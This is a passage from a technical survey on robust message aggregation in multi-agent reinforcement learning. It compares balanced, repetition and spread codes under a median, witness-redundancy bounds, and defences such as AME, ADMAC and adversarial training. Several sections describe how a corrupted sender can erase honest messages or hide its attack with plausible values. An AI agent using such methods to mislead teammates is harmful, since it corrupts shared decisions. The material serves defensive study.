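A balanced code gets private numbers through by arranging the other senders around them. In coordinate 1, sender 1 writes 0.6, two other senders always write +1, and the remaining two always write −1. The middle value is then 0.6. The same arrangement works in all five coordinates at once:

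| | Coord. 1 | Coord. 2 | Coord. 3 | Coord. 4 | Coord. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender 1 | **0.6** | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sender 2 | +1 | **−0.2** | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Sender 3 | +1 | +1 | **0.1** | −1 | −1 |
| Sender 4 | −1 | +1 | +1 | **0.9** | −1 |
| Sender 5 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | **−0.5** |
| Median | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Median if sender 5 reverses its constants | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | its choice |

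All five private numbers pass through the median unchanged. The last row shows the output if sender 5 is corrupted and swaps +1 and −1, which removes the four honest numbers. Sender 5 can force one of the two limits in each honest sender's coordinate and can choose any value from −1 to 1 in its own.

The breakdown point is still three senders out of five, because one corrupted sender can't push any coordinate outside the range from −1 to 1. But the honest values are also in that range, so an error of that size is enough to erase them. Clipping messages to this range doesn't help, because the attack stays inside it. An attacker could also avoid the suspicious values of exactly ±1. If sender 5 writes 0.8 in coordinate 1, the median there is 0.8, which looks like an honest report.

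The balanced code also passes through other robust aggregators. The trimmed mean with $k=1$ drops one −1 and one +1 and returns $(-1+0.6+1)/3 = 0.2$, which the receiver policy can multiply by three to recover 0.6. After this rescaling, one corrupted sender can add or subtract up to 2, depending on its role, which is the full width of the honest range. SoftSort's median at $\tau=1$ returns 0.56 when the message is 0.6.

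### What clean training rewards

In CommNet's lever game, a repetition code is useless in the first exchange because each agent knows only its own identity. A team trained through a median would have to learn something like a balanced code or lose most of the information.

When agents observe the same quantity, whether a repetition code outperforms a balanced code depends on message length. Suppose five senders measure the quantity with independent, normally distributed errors of variance $\sigma^2$. With one coordinate, a repetition code gives the receiver the median of the five readings, with variance $0.29\sigma^2$, while a balanced code gives it one sender's reading, with variance $\sigma^2$. With five coordinates, a balanced code delivers all five readings separately, and the receiver policy can average them to reach $0.20\sigma^2$. Repeating the median five times still leaves $0.29\sigma^2$.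 Clean reward therefore favours repetition only when messages are short and several agents have something in common to report. Once messages are long enough, it slightly favours the fragile balanced code.

### Whether a balanced code would arise and last

Separate encoders could start with a balanced code by accident, without any agreement between them. Suppose each encoder begins with a random offset in every coordinate, and these offsets are much larger than the variation due to observations. In each coordinate, the sender with the middle offset then sets the median at every step, because two senders are always above it and two are always below. If each sender is equally likely to have the middle offset, the probability that all five set the median in at least one coordinate is 4% with five coordinates and 86% with 16.

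The gradient then tends to preserve this arrangement. The middle sender gets the whole gradient in its coordinate and learns to encode its observation there. The other four get no gradient in that coordinate, so their values there don't change and the gap stays open.

If one of the middle sender's values grows to 1.2, above an outer sender at +1, the median becomes 1 and the outer sender gets the gradient. If the receiver policy can use the difference between 1.0 and 1.2, raising the median lowers its loss, so gradient descent moves the outer sender up and widens the gap between the outer senders. Weight decay, which shrinks parameters towards zero, would pull the outer senders inwards, but only until they begin to limit the median and the gradient pushes them back out. A balanced code therefore seems stable under clean training. The clean loss does not push it towards repetition, because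 the loss includes no corrupted sender.

A shared encoder without agent identities makes the code harder to learn, because two agents with the same observation send the same message and so cannot take opposite +1 and −1 roles. The agents could still use irrelevant differences between their observations to choose signs. For example, each message coordinate could be assigned to a place on the map. The agent at that place would write its number in the coordinate, and every other agent would write +1 or −1 according to some unrelated detail. If these signs are independent and equally likely, then with five senders the four signs split evenly in 37.5% of steps, and the median is the agent's number. In the other steps the median is +1 or −1, which the receiver policy can learn to ignore. With nine senders, the even split occurs in 27% of steps.

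A shared encoder that receives the agent's identity as an input, as CommNet's does in the lever game, can assign fixed roles, which makes the full balanced code possible again. But sharing weakens one part of the stability argument. A gradient through the middle sender changes weights that the outer senders also use, so their messages can drift even though their own gradient weights are zero. A change to a common offset moves all five messages equally and preserves their order, but other changes can move an outer sender's message into the gap, where that sender starts to receive its own gradients.

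Leaving out identities therefore discourages the fragile code, but it is a crude defence because it also prevents agents from learning different roles, which many tasks need.

### How many senders must know something

Whatever code the encoders learn, a corrupted sender can lie about what it has seen, and honest teammates can contradict it only if they have seen the same thing. In *DRACO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) proved exactly how much overlap in data is required when machines train a model together. Each machine computes gradients on the data it holds and sends a combined result to a server. For any encoder and decoder, the server can recover the exact sum of gradients despite $f$ corrupted machines only if at least $2f+1$ machines hold each piece of data.

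The proof also applies to agents. Suppose only senders A and B can see whether a road is clear, and one sender may be corrupted. In one situation, the road is clear, A is honest, and B sends what it would send if the road were blocked. In another, the road is blocked, B is honest, and A sends what it would send if the road were clear. The other senders know nothing about the road, so they send the same messages in both situations. The receiver therefore gets identical messages in two situations that call for different actions, and no encoder, aggregator or receiver policy can distinguish them. With $f$ corrupted senders, the same argument works for any group of up to $2f$ witnesses, split into two groups of at most $f$.

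No encoder can therefore guarantee that a lone observation is trustworthy, but a receiver can still make a sensible guess. If a collision is 100 times as bad as braking, a car should brake for a lone warning that has more than a 1% chance of being true. A receiver policy could learn to do this, but not if the median removes the warning before the policy receives it.

Having $2f+1$ witnesses is necessary but not sufficient, because a median counts every sender, including those with nothing to report. Suppose three of five senders have seen an obstacle and send 1, while the other two send 0. The median is 1. If one witness is corrupted and sends 0, the median becomes 0, even though two honest witnesses remain and no honest sender disagrees with them, because the uninformed senders' zeros count as votes for 0. If the two uninformed senders send −2 and +2 instead, the median stays at 1 whatever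 a single corrupted sender does.

This construction connects the repetition code with the balanced code. Let $n$ be odd, let an odd number $w$ of senders report the same value, and let half of the others stay above its range and half below. With $f$ corrupted senders, at most $(n-w)/2 + f$ values can lie on the wrong side of the honest report. The median remains correct as long as this number is no more than $(n-1)/2$, which gives

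$$f \le \frac{w-1}{2}$$

This matches the theoretical limit exactly. For five senders:

| Senders that report the value | What the others send | Corrupted senders tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | two above, two below | 0 |
| 3 | both send 0 | 0 |
| 3 | one above, one below | 1 |
| 5 | (no others) | 2 |

The outer senders must know which coordinates don't concern them, so the best version again depends on identities or some other agreed way to assign roles. Clean training doesn't favor the robust version with three witnesses over the one with zeros, because both give the right median when all senders are honest.

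Chen and colleagues could choose the redundancy they needed. One of their codes divides the machines into groups of $2f+1$, gives every member of a group the same data, and takes a majority vote within each group. A team of agents cannot assign observations in this way, because what an agent sees depends on where it is. The agents could learn to stay close enough for three of them to see the same things, but they would then cover less ground. Extra rounds of communication don't solve the problem either. If one agent sees an obstacle and four teammates repeat its report, all five send the same report, but only one of them saw the obstacle.

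### What is known about learned redundancy

Several methods train communicating teams to be more robust, but most of their evaluations measure task performance and not the content of the messages. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* also measures the communication itself. Its method, DMAC, retrains an existing team against an adversary that blocks communication channels. The adversary is rewarded for lowering the team's reward and for blocking few channels, so it has to find the critical ones.

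On a StarCraft map with nine agents, DMAC raised one team's win rate from 27.8% to 60.4% under a learned attack on the team's messages. Without an attack, the win rate also rose slightly, from 81.2% to 83.7%. Communication was spread more evenly across channels, with the standard deviation of use falling from 14.0 to 9.0. Use of the least-used channel rose from 8.2 to 15.2, while average use hardly changed.

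Evenly spread traffic doesn't establish that the messages are redundant. These statistics would look perfectly even for a repetition code, in which every channel carries the same information, but also for a balanced code, in which every channel carries something different and all of them are necessary. The higher win rates under attack are better evidence that the team no longer depended on a few senders, though the receivers might instead have learned to trust messages less.

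In *Message-Dropout*, Kim, Cho and Sung (2019) dropped whole messages at random during training instead of choosing critical ones. Each incoming message had a fixed probability of being replaced with zeros, but the agent's own observation was always kept. In a pursuit game with six or eight agents, dropping 20% to 30% of messages gave the best results even when all links worked. When half the links failed after training, the dropout-trained team caught more targets than a team trained without dropout and a team that never communicated. When every link failed, the dropout-trained team did worse than the team that never communicated.

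The messages in these main tests were the agents' raw observations, so dropout could not change what the agents sent. The experiment shows that receivers can learn to cope with missing messages, but it does not show how dropout affects encoders. With learned messages and a median, dropout should favour repetition. If each of five messages becomes zero with probability 0.2, a repetition code still gives the right median as long as no more than two are missing, which happens in 94% of steps. A balanced code stays fully intact only when all five arrive, which happens in 33% of steps. Losing an outer sender blocks part of the private number's range, and losing the middle sender removes the number. Dropout is therefore a simple way to make clean training favour repetition, which it otherwise does not do, but it works only for facts that several agents can observe.

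A different approach reduces what messages contain. In MAGI, the method of Ding, Du and colleagues, in *Learning Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Communication via Graph Information Bottleneck* (2024), training minimises

$$-I(Y;M) + \beta\, I(D;M)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. $Y$ is the chosen actions, $M$ is the message representation, and $D$ is the agents' features and the links between them. The loss keeps information that predicts actions and discards the rest, which leaves less irrelevant detail for noise to disturb. Under noise and attacks, adding this loss raised the win rate from 60.1% to 82.9% on one StarCraft map and from 42.8% to 57.8% on a harder map.

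These results are also win rates. $M$ is the representation that an agent forms after combining its neighbours' features, so the penalty applies to the combined result. That representation could be identical whether one sender or five contributed a fact, and the loss would then be identical too. MAGI's robustness therefore doesn't imply that senders agree.

In a preliminary test, Ding and colleagues tried to disrupt communication by removing random links, but this did little harm, so they used a stronger attack that searches for damaging changes. Zuo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MUTE*, similarly removed 80% to 90% of communication from trained teams while keeping performance comparable to leading methods. Many learned messages are evidently dispensable in these tasks. Those messages would help a robust aggregator if they are duplicates, but not if they are useless.

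The clearest learned agreement comes from methods that train for it directly. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (Lo, Foerster and colleagues, 2023) trains message encoders with a loss that makes messages from nearby moments of the same episode more similar and messages from different episodes less similar, on the assumption that teammates with partial views of one situation should describe it in similar terms. Reward trains the rest of the policy but not the encoder's final message layers. In three small coordination tasks, the method outperformed several baselines, including DIAL. *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (2025) uses a related loss and reports that agents with different observations produced nearly identical messages. Its agents learned by imitating experts, without reinforcement learning.

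The agreement loss may offer a way around the median's sparse gradient. It acts on the messages before they reach the aggregator, so every sender gets a training signal at every step, whatever its rank. It also pushes towards repetition, which clean reward doesn't. But it can suppress information that only one agent has, since such information makes that agent's message differ from the others. A team could apply the loss to some coordinates and leave the rest free, but the free coordinates could then settle into a balanced code.

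### Redundancy within one message

Song and colleagues spread each fact across a whole message instead of across several senders. They represent each attribute and value by a long random vector and combine these vectors with fixed operations. The messages usually have up to 256 numbers. Every fact affects many coordinates, so random noise in individual coordinates does little damage.

The evaluation measured how well the similarity ranking of observations agreed with that of the transmitted messages. On a foraging task, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.62 at the highest noise level, and from 0.86 to 0.44 for messages from a neural encoder. But a fixed procedure produces these messages, and reward never changes them, so the result doesn't show what training would produce. The redundancy among a message's 256 numbers also gives no direct protection from a corrupted sender,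 which can replace all of them at once.

Spreading information out could still help private messages through a median. Song and colleagues combine messages by a weighted sum, but the effect of a median is easy to calculate for a simplified version. Suppose each of five senders transmits a random pattern of 256 values, all +1 or −1, chosen from a list of patterns that the receiver knows. The median in each coordinate is then a majority vote. It matches any one sender's value with probability

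$$\frac12 + \binom{4}{2}\frac{1}{2^5} = 0.6875$$

A transmitted pattern therefore matches the median in about 176 of 256 coordinates. A pattern that nobody sent matches in about 128, with a standard deviation of 8. The difference of 48 is six standard deviations, so the receiver can identify all five private messages from a single combined vector.

This spread code is less fragile than the balanced code, in which one corrupted sender can erase all four honest numbers. To erase one teammate's message in the spread code, a corrupted sender has to know that message and transmit the opposite sign in every coordinate. That teammate's agreement with the median then falls to 50%, but the other three honest senders' agreement rises to 75%. The $2f+1$ limit still applies, because the corrupted sender can transmit a false pattern from a teammate's list, and the receiver then finds two contradictory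 reports with equal support.

The spread code uses many coordinates to carry very little information, and idle senders must transmit different patterns rather than a common one. It would be inefficient for the small messages that otherwise suit robust aggregation. However, it shows that a warning from a single sender can survive a median if the encoders learn to spread it across many coordinates.

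### Measuring redundancy in learned messages

The simplest measurement is agreement between senders. For each coordinate, one can subtract each sender's average and correlate the remaining values across senders during normal episodes. Subtracting the average matters because the outer senders of a balanced code transmit constants. Lo and colleagues instead measured whether agents communicate alike when they receive the same observations. Agents that share a language in this sense can still send unrelated messages in practice because they see different things.

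A median also makes it possible to record, at almost no cost, which sender sets each coordinate. A single sender that always sets a coordinate is a sign of a balanced code. For the constructed examples, with independent yes-or-no facts in the last row, the measurements would be:

| Measurement | Repetition | Balanced | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between senders | near 1 | none | near 0 |
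| Steps in which the most frequent sender sets a coordinate | about 20% | 100% | about 20%, with random tie-breaking |
| Honest messages that one corrupted sender can erase | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Information per sender, added up, minus the joint information | 4 bits | 0 | 0 |

Measuring the loss when a sender falls silent can understate the value of its message. Zuo and colleagues define this value as the difference in expected team reward with and without the message. They point out that if two messages carry the same useful information, hiding either one barely lowers the reward, so both appear worthless. Their method keeps only one of the two, which saves bandwidth but removes the duplicate that a median needs.

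Silencing groups of senders shows whether their messages are duplicates or useless. If performance stays level when any two of three senders are silenced but drops when all three are, the three were carrying the same information. Every group can be tested in a small team, since five senders form only 31 non-empty groups. The receiver should also be tested with messages set to the highest and lowest values seen in training, because silence is a much milder fault than a deliberately false message.

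The third quantity is the information that each sender carries. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) uses the mutual information between one sender's message and the receiver's action. This measures influence, which is not the same as usefulness. Zuo and colleagues give the example of a misleading message that changes the receiver's action and lowers the reward, yet scores highly. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) measures information about a target, such as the position of a hidden obstacle, beyond what the receiver already observes. If $Z$ is the target and $o_i$ the receiver's observation, a simple measure of redundancy between senders is

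$$R = \sum_j I(Z;m_j\mid o_i) - I(Z;m_1,\dots,m_n\mid o_i)$$

If five senders report the same yes-or-no fact, each message carries one bit and the five together still carry only one bit, so $R=4$. If they report five independent facts and $Z$ includes them all, $R=0$. $R$ can be negative when two messages reveal the target only in combination. $R$ is hard to estimate for long messages, but training a classifier to predict the target from one message, and then from all of them, gives a rough estimate.

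A researcher can find where information is lost by recording one trained team's messages, passing them through several aggregators, and training a receiver policy for each. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* proves that when the messages are fixed, any difference in how much the receivers' actions reveal about the target must arise after the messages were sent. A second recording, from a team trained through a median, would then show whether its encoders had adapted, and whether they had learned to repeat information or merely to get private numbers past the median.

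## Training with corrupted messages present

Training on honest messages alone does not favour a redundant code. A designer can add corrupted messages to the training in two ways. They can be random, like the output of a broken sensor, or an attacker can choose them to do as much harm as possible. Write $m_H$ for the honest messages, $b$ for the corrupted ones and $D$ for a fixed distribution of random faults. The three training conditions then minimise

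$$\text{clean: } \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(m)\big] \qquad \text{random: } \mathbb{E}_{b\sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(m_H,b)\big] \qquad \text{attacker: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_b \mathcal{L}(m_H,b)\Big]$$

Training under the last condition is called adversarial training. It alternates between searching for a harmful $b$ and updating the network against it.

### How often a sender must fail before redundancy pays

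Even rare corruption can reverse the balanced code's small advantage in clean training. Suppose five senders measure a quantity on a scale from −1 to 1. The true value is 0.3, and the senders' errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. When all the senders are honest, averaging the balanced code's five medians gives a mean squared error of 0.0020, compared with 0.0029 for a repetition code.

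One attacker can move the balanced code's estimate from 0.3 to −0.48, a squared error of about 0.6, but can barely move the repetition code's estimate. The repetition code therefore has the lower loss if the attacker is present in more than about one step in 700. If the corrupted sender instead transmits uniform random numbers between −1 and 1, the balanced code's squared error is about 0.064, and the threshold rises to about one step in 70. Both thresholds assume that the receiver policy keeps averaging the five coordinates.

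Gradient descent may not find repetition even if repetition has a lower loss. Suppose a coordinate has one honest report between two senders near +1 and two near −1. If one of the upper senders fails and transmits a random value inside this range, the median is the lower of the honest report and the random value, so the outer honest senders still get no gradient. If the failed sender transmits a value below −1, the median is one of the honest values near −1, and the sender of that value gets the gradient.

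Gradient descent then moves this outer sender towards the value the receiver needed. If the sender can observe that value, it can learn to report it, which is a step towards repetition. If it cannot observe the value, it can only move its constant inwards, which limits what an attacker can do but also cuts off part of the honest range. Random faults in training should therefore come from a wider range than honest messages do. This conclusion comes from arithmetic on a constructed code, and no published experiment has tested it on trained encoders.

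### Random outliers

Gould and colleagues compared clean training with training on random outliers, in point-cloud networks rather than teams of agents. They replaced the max pooling in PointNet with a mean or one of their robust penalties. The networks classified objects from ModelNet40, a set of computer-drawn objects in 40 classes, using 2,048 points per object scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1. To corrupt an object, they replaced a random share of its points with points drawn uniformly from the ball.

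All the networks had 0.8 million parameters and were trained for 60 epochs. Penalties with an outlier threshold used $\alpha=1$. The experiment did not include a plain median or trimmed mean. The closest substitute is the truncated quadratic, which averages the values near the output and ignores the rest. The table gives accuracy in percent. When training included outliers, it used the same outlier rate as testing.

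| Outliers in test | Training | Maximum | Mean | Huber | Welsch | Truncated quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | clean | 6.5 | 83.9 | 85.3 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| 10% | with outliers | 79.4 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 86.6 | 85.5 |
| 20% | clean | 6.0 | 79.6 | 81.1 | 84.7 | 84.9 |
| 20% | with outliers | 76.2 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 85.5 |
| 50% | clean | 4.9 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 44.1 | 57.9 |
| 50% | with outliers | 72.0 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 83.9 |
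| 90% | clean | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 90% | with outliers | 29.7 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 65.3 | 61.8 |

After clean training, the truncated quadratic is 5.3 points ahead of the mean at 20% outliers and 25 points ahead at 50%. After training with outliers, the lead shrinks to 0.7 points at 20% and disappears at 50%. The rest of the network can evidently learn to compensate for a weak aggregator when trained with outliers. The truncated quadratic also needed this training to perform well at 50%. The remaining differences between the mean and the robust penalties are mostly a point or two, which is too small to rank them with only one accuracy figure per setting.

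A likely reason is that many random outliers together have a predictable effect on a mean. With a fraction $p$ of outliers, the average feature is roughly

$$(1-p)\,\mu_{\text{object}} + p\,\mu_{\text{outlier}} + \text{noise}$$

The middle term is the same for every object, so the layers after the pooling step can learn to subtract it. If outlier features have standard deviation $s$, the noise they add has standard deviation $s\sqrt{p/n}$. For 2,048 points and 50% outliers, this is only $0.016s$.

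The results on the experiment's other metric, mean average precision, fit this explanation. This metric depends on how well the scores for each class rank the objects, so adding a constant to all the scores for one class hardly affects it. At 50% outliers, the truncated quadratic trained on clean data classifies 57.9% of objects correctly but has a mean average precision of 85.3 out of 100. For the mean, the figures are 32.9% and 62.3. Part of the error therefore looks like a common shift that later layers could undo.

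A small team cannot rely on this. One random message out of five adds noise of $0.2s$ to the mean, about 13 times as much as in the point clouds, and the noise differs at every step, so the receiver cannot subtract it. The outliers in the point clouds also went through the same encoder as the real points, so the encoder could learn to map suspicious positions to harmless features. An agent with a broken sensor and a working encoder is similar, but a hostile sender can bypass the encoder and transmit any vector.

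It also matters that the outlier rate was the same in training and testing. The shift in the mean depends on $p$, so a receiver trained to subtract the shift for 50% outliers would subtract too much when every sender is honest. A team that trains for random faults should therefore vary the number of faults and include some training steps without any.

### An attacker in the training loop

Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, trained point-cloud networks against an attacker and compared pooling methods. Their attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the points in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. The objects span −1 to 1, and after each step the attack pulls back any coordinate that has moved more than 0.05. It took seven steps for each training example and 200 in the final test.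 The table gives accuracy in percent on ModelNet40 for three networks that encode points differently.

| Pooling | PointNet, clean | PointNet, attacked | DeepSets, attacked | DSS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 80.5 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 21.5 |
| Sum | 76.3 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 25.3 |
| Median | 84.6 | 7.5 | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| Attention | 73.5 | 22.1 | 23.2 | 23.9 |
| FSPool | 82.8 | 29.8 | 25.3 | 26.1 |
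| DeepSym | 82.7 | 33.6 | 26.9 | 31.4 |

Of the three fixed methods, the median had the best clean accuracy and the worst accuracy under attack in every network. The sum stands in for the mean here because it is the mean multiplied by the number of points.

A median protects against arbitrary changes to a minority of its inputs, but the attacker in this experiment could move every point slightly. If all the inputs rise by 0.05, the median rises by 0.05, as the mean does. The poor result shows that adversarial training through a median can go wrong, but not that a median fails against a few corrupted senders.

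Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to the training attack working too slowly. They tracked the loss while attacking networks trained without an attacker, and the attack needed many more steps to raise the loss when the network used a median than when it used a maximum or a sum. The seven steps used in training therefore produced weak attacks, and the network trained on nearly clean examples. This explains why its accuracy was high on clean inputs but low under attack.

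The median's sparse gradient may explain why the attack progresses slowly. Suppose 1,024 values are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, and an attacker with seven steps tries to raise their median by moving each value at most 0.05. At each step the gradient reaches only the current middle value. Once that value passes its neighbour, moving it further doesn't change the median, so the attacker has to move the neighbour instead. After seven steps the median has risen by about 0.01. A mean would have risen by the full 0.05, because every value moves at every step. With the smaller steps of the 200-step test, the attack on the median needs about 150 steps to reach 0.05.

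Some other results fit this account. In a separate test of adversarially trained PointNets, the median had the highest accuracy of all the methods against a one-step attack (77.6%, compared with 44.4% for the sum), so that attack alone would have made it look like the most robust choice. But it had the lowest accuracy against a 200-step attack with momentum (14.5%, compared with 37.5%). When Sun and colleagues increased the number of steps further, the median's accuracy was still falling at 1,000 steps, while the other methods had usually levelled off by 200.

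The ReLU units just before the pooling step in PointNet may be part of the problem, because they can block the gradient through a median completely. They cannot be the whole explanation, because the median also did worst in the DeepSets network, which uses a unit whose derivative is not zero for negative inputs.

FSPool and DeepSym did better under attack. Like the median and trimmed mean, FSPool sorts the values in each coordinate and takes a weighted sum $\sum_r c_r x_{(r)}$, but it learns the weights $c_r$. DeepSym passes the sorted values through a small network. Trained with 20 attack steps, DeepSym reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, 28.5 points more than the maximum did. Attention, which gives each point a single weight for all coordinates, did about as well as the sum.

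With learned weights, the median's guarantee no longer holds, because a single corrupted sender can move the output without limit if the largest or smallest value has a nonzero weight. A team could keep the $k$ outermost weights on each side at zero and learn the others, which would preserve the trimmed mean's breakdown point. For nine messages of 16 numbers and $k=2$, that leaves 80 weights to learn. It is unknown whether this would help agents, but testing it would require few resources.

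### Finding the worst message

An attacker that follows the gradient does even worse against a small team's median. The median gives an extreme message a gradient weight of zero, so an attack that starts from one never moves, and the team only trains against that starting message.

For a median, the attacker doesn't need this gradient. With $n$ senders, $n$ odd, and $f$ of them corrupted, write the honest values in one coordinate in order as $h_{(1)} \le \dots \le h_{(n-f)}$. The attacker can set the median to any value in

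$$\left[\,h_{\left(\frac{n+1}{2}-f\right)},\; h_{\left(\frac{n+1}{2}\right)}\right]$$

and to nothing outside it. In the running example this is the interval from 1.0 to 1.1. The attacker can therefore search for the most harmful combined message within these intervals, following the gradient of the receiver's loss with respect to the combined message, and then transmit the result from every corrupted sender. That gradient does not pass through the median at all. The search still isn't certain to find the worst case, since the receiver policy is a nonlinear network, but it removes the obstacle that made the point-cloud attack slow.

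Sun and colleagues used a similar shortcut against DUP-Net, a defence that discards points far from their neighbours and then fills in the gaps with a second network. DUP-Net kept 84.5% accuracy against an attack aimed only at the classifier behind it. When Sun and colleagues instead treated the choice of discarded points as fixed at each step, so that the gradient could pass through the remaining points, accuracy fell to zero. Hard trimming also discards some inputs and passes on the rest, so a test that ignores the trimming step can overstate robustness in the same way.

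### Training on random subsets of messages

The Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), by Sun and colleagues (2022), a different group from the point-cloud researchers, is the clearest test of a median in communicating agents. It trains agents on random subsets of $k$ honest messages and, at deployment, takes a median or vote over the actions chosen from different subsets. The agents therefore never see a corrupted message in training, but they learn to act with most messages missing.

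With $N$ agents and $C$ corrupted senders, the median of the actions stays within the range of actions from clean subsets if more than half of the subsets are clean:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac12\binom{N-1}{k}$$

A majority vote requires more agreement. The winning action must have more votes than there are subsets with a corrupted message. With eight incoming messages, two of them corrupted, and $k=2$, it needs at least 14 of the 28 votes.

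The choice of $k$ trades protection against information. For eight incoming messages, the condition on the median gives:

| Subset size k | Subsets | Corrupted senders tolerated | Subsets that contain a given message | Gradient variance if the receiver averages the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 12.5% | σ² |
| 2 | 28 | 2 | 25% | 0.50 σ² |
| 3 | 56 | 1 | 37.5% | 0.33 σ² |
| 4 | 70 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 σ² |
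| 8 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.13 σ² |

The last column assumes independent senders, as in the earlier comparison of aggregators. With learned messages, AME would avoid the worst features of a median's gradient. It chooses messages at random, regardless of their content, so an unusual message gets as much training signal as a typical one. A fact is also more likely to reach the receiver if more senders report it. At $k=2$ with eight senders, a fact reported by one sender reaches the receiver in 25% of training steps, and a fact reported by three does so in 64%.

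A vote over actions, as in AME, can also preserve information that a median of messages would remove. Suppose three of eight senders report an obstacle, the others have nothing to report, and the receiver's policy brakes whenever the pair of messages it sees contains a warning. Of the 28 possible pairs, 18 contain a warning, so the agent brakes. A median of the messages would remove the warning unless at least five senders reported it. A single warning would still be outvoted in AME, because only seven of the 28 pairs contain it.

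Sun and colleagues tested AME with $k=2$ on two main tasks. In one, nine agents search for food of their own colour and tell each other where they have seen it. In the other, ten distributors share the customer demand they have observed so they can plan their stock. Some attackers followed simple rules, such as sending random messages, and others were trained to minimise the victim's reward by reinforcement learning, which needs no gradient through the median or the vote.

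With one or two corrupted senders, AME's reward stayed close to its level without an attack. With three, more than its guarantee covers, AME still did better than the alternatives. Under attack, undefended agents and agents with adversarial training sometimes did worse than agents that never communicated. Without an attack, AME's reward rose with $k$.

The vote only partly explains AME's success. Sun and colleagues also tested an agent that acts on one random pair of messages with no vote. Under attack from two senders, it still did much better than an undefended agent in the food task. A random pair is clean with probability 15/28, or 54%, so an agent that relies on few messages at a time is less exposed even without the vote.

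AME also has a guarantee for the reward of a whole episode, which a robust message aggregator lacks. For continuous actions, the expected discounted reward under attack is at least

$$V_{\text{clean}} - \frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}$$

$V_{\text{clean}}$ is the expected reward of the subset policy without an attack, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The two $\epsilon$ terms measure how much the immediate reward and the next-state probabilities can differ between actions within the range that the policy outputs for clean subsets.

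The bound is weak unless these actions have almost the same effect. If $\gamma=0.99$ and the reward per step is at most 1, $V_{\max}$ is 100. If both $\epsilon$ terms are 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 100, which is all of $V_{\max}$. The bound also assumes that the other agents' policies are fixed. In both main tasks, one agent's action has no effect on the others, so the experiments don't show what happens when a misled agent interferes with its teammates.

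A third experiment used learned messages instead of fixed protocols. Nine agents each saw a small patch of a handwritten digit, exchanged messages of 32 numbers and predicted the digit together. Without AME, each agent averaged the incoming messages, and learned attacks greatly reduced precision. AME kept precision much higher. Random subsets should encourage the encoders to repeat information, but Sun and colleagues, who measured precision and recall in this task, did not measure whether the encoders had learned to do so.

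### When each agent knows something different

Yu, Qiu and colleagues compared AME with adversarial training, an undefended attention model and their own method, ADMAC, in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2024). Teams of five agents had to finish each of three tasks in as few steps as possible. In one task, Treasure Hunt, each agent knows where its own treasure is but cannot collect it, so it must tell the others. Agents learned their messages in this task and in a pursuit game, but used a fixed protocol in a food-collecting task.

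AME performed badly even without an attack. Yu and colleagues explain that following the consensus prevents an agent from using information that only one teammate has. In Treasure Hunt, exactly one agent knows each location at the start, which is the worst case for any vote or median. With four incoming messages and one corrupted sender, AME's guarantee for continuous actions also requires $k=1$, so each candidate action would depend on a single message.

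The attacks also went beyond what AME's guarantee covers. The attacker altered each message with a given probability rather than controlling a fixed number of senders. If that probability is 0.3 and the choices are independent, at least two of four incoming messages are corrupted 35% of the time, which leaves no majority of honest messages.

ADMAC reduces the influence of suspicious messages and does not look for a consensus. Each agent scores the possible actions from its own observations and adds a weighted contribution from every message:

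$$v_i = f_{\text{own}}(h_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\, f_{\text{message}}(o_i, m_j)$$

Here $h_i$ is the agent's memory of what it has seen, and a softmax turns the scores $v_i$ into action probabilities. A separate network, the reliability estimator, uses the message, the observation and the memory to set each weight $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The estimator can give a low weight to a message that places the target somewhere the agent has already searched.

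Yu and colleagues first train the policy and the message encoders without attacks. They then replace some messages with random or gradient-based ones and label each message by whether it supports the action the agent would have chosen without interference. The receiver's estimator learns to predict these labels, while the encoders stay unchanged.

ADMAC had the best overall results across the three tasks and four kinds of attack. An idealised version with a perfect estimator did better, so the estimator's accuracy limits the method. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ADMAC performs poorly when messages contain unique information, because the receiver has nothing to check them against. A median has the same problem when only one agent reports something, but ADMAC can give that report partial weight instead of removing it.

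The two papers report conflicting results for adversarial training. In the AME experiments, it worked no better than having no defence. Sun and colleagues suggest that the changes to messages were too large, and the corrupted senders too unpredictable, for agents to adapt. Yu and colleagues found that adversarial training helped under strong attacks but slightly reduced performance when there were none. The difference cannot be due to learned messages, because adversarial training also failed in the AME digit task, where agents did learn their messages. The teams, attacks and training procedures all differed, so the conflict remains unresolved.

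### Training against more than one attacker

Adversarial training can also fail because the agents adapt to one attacker but remain vulnerable to others. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, address this with R-MACRL, which adds a filter to the communication channel. One network in the filter estimates which messages are malicious, and another tries to restore them before the agents' usual aggregator combines them. During training, the filter learns from labels that identify the malicious messages and from the team's reward.

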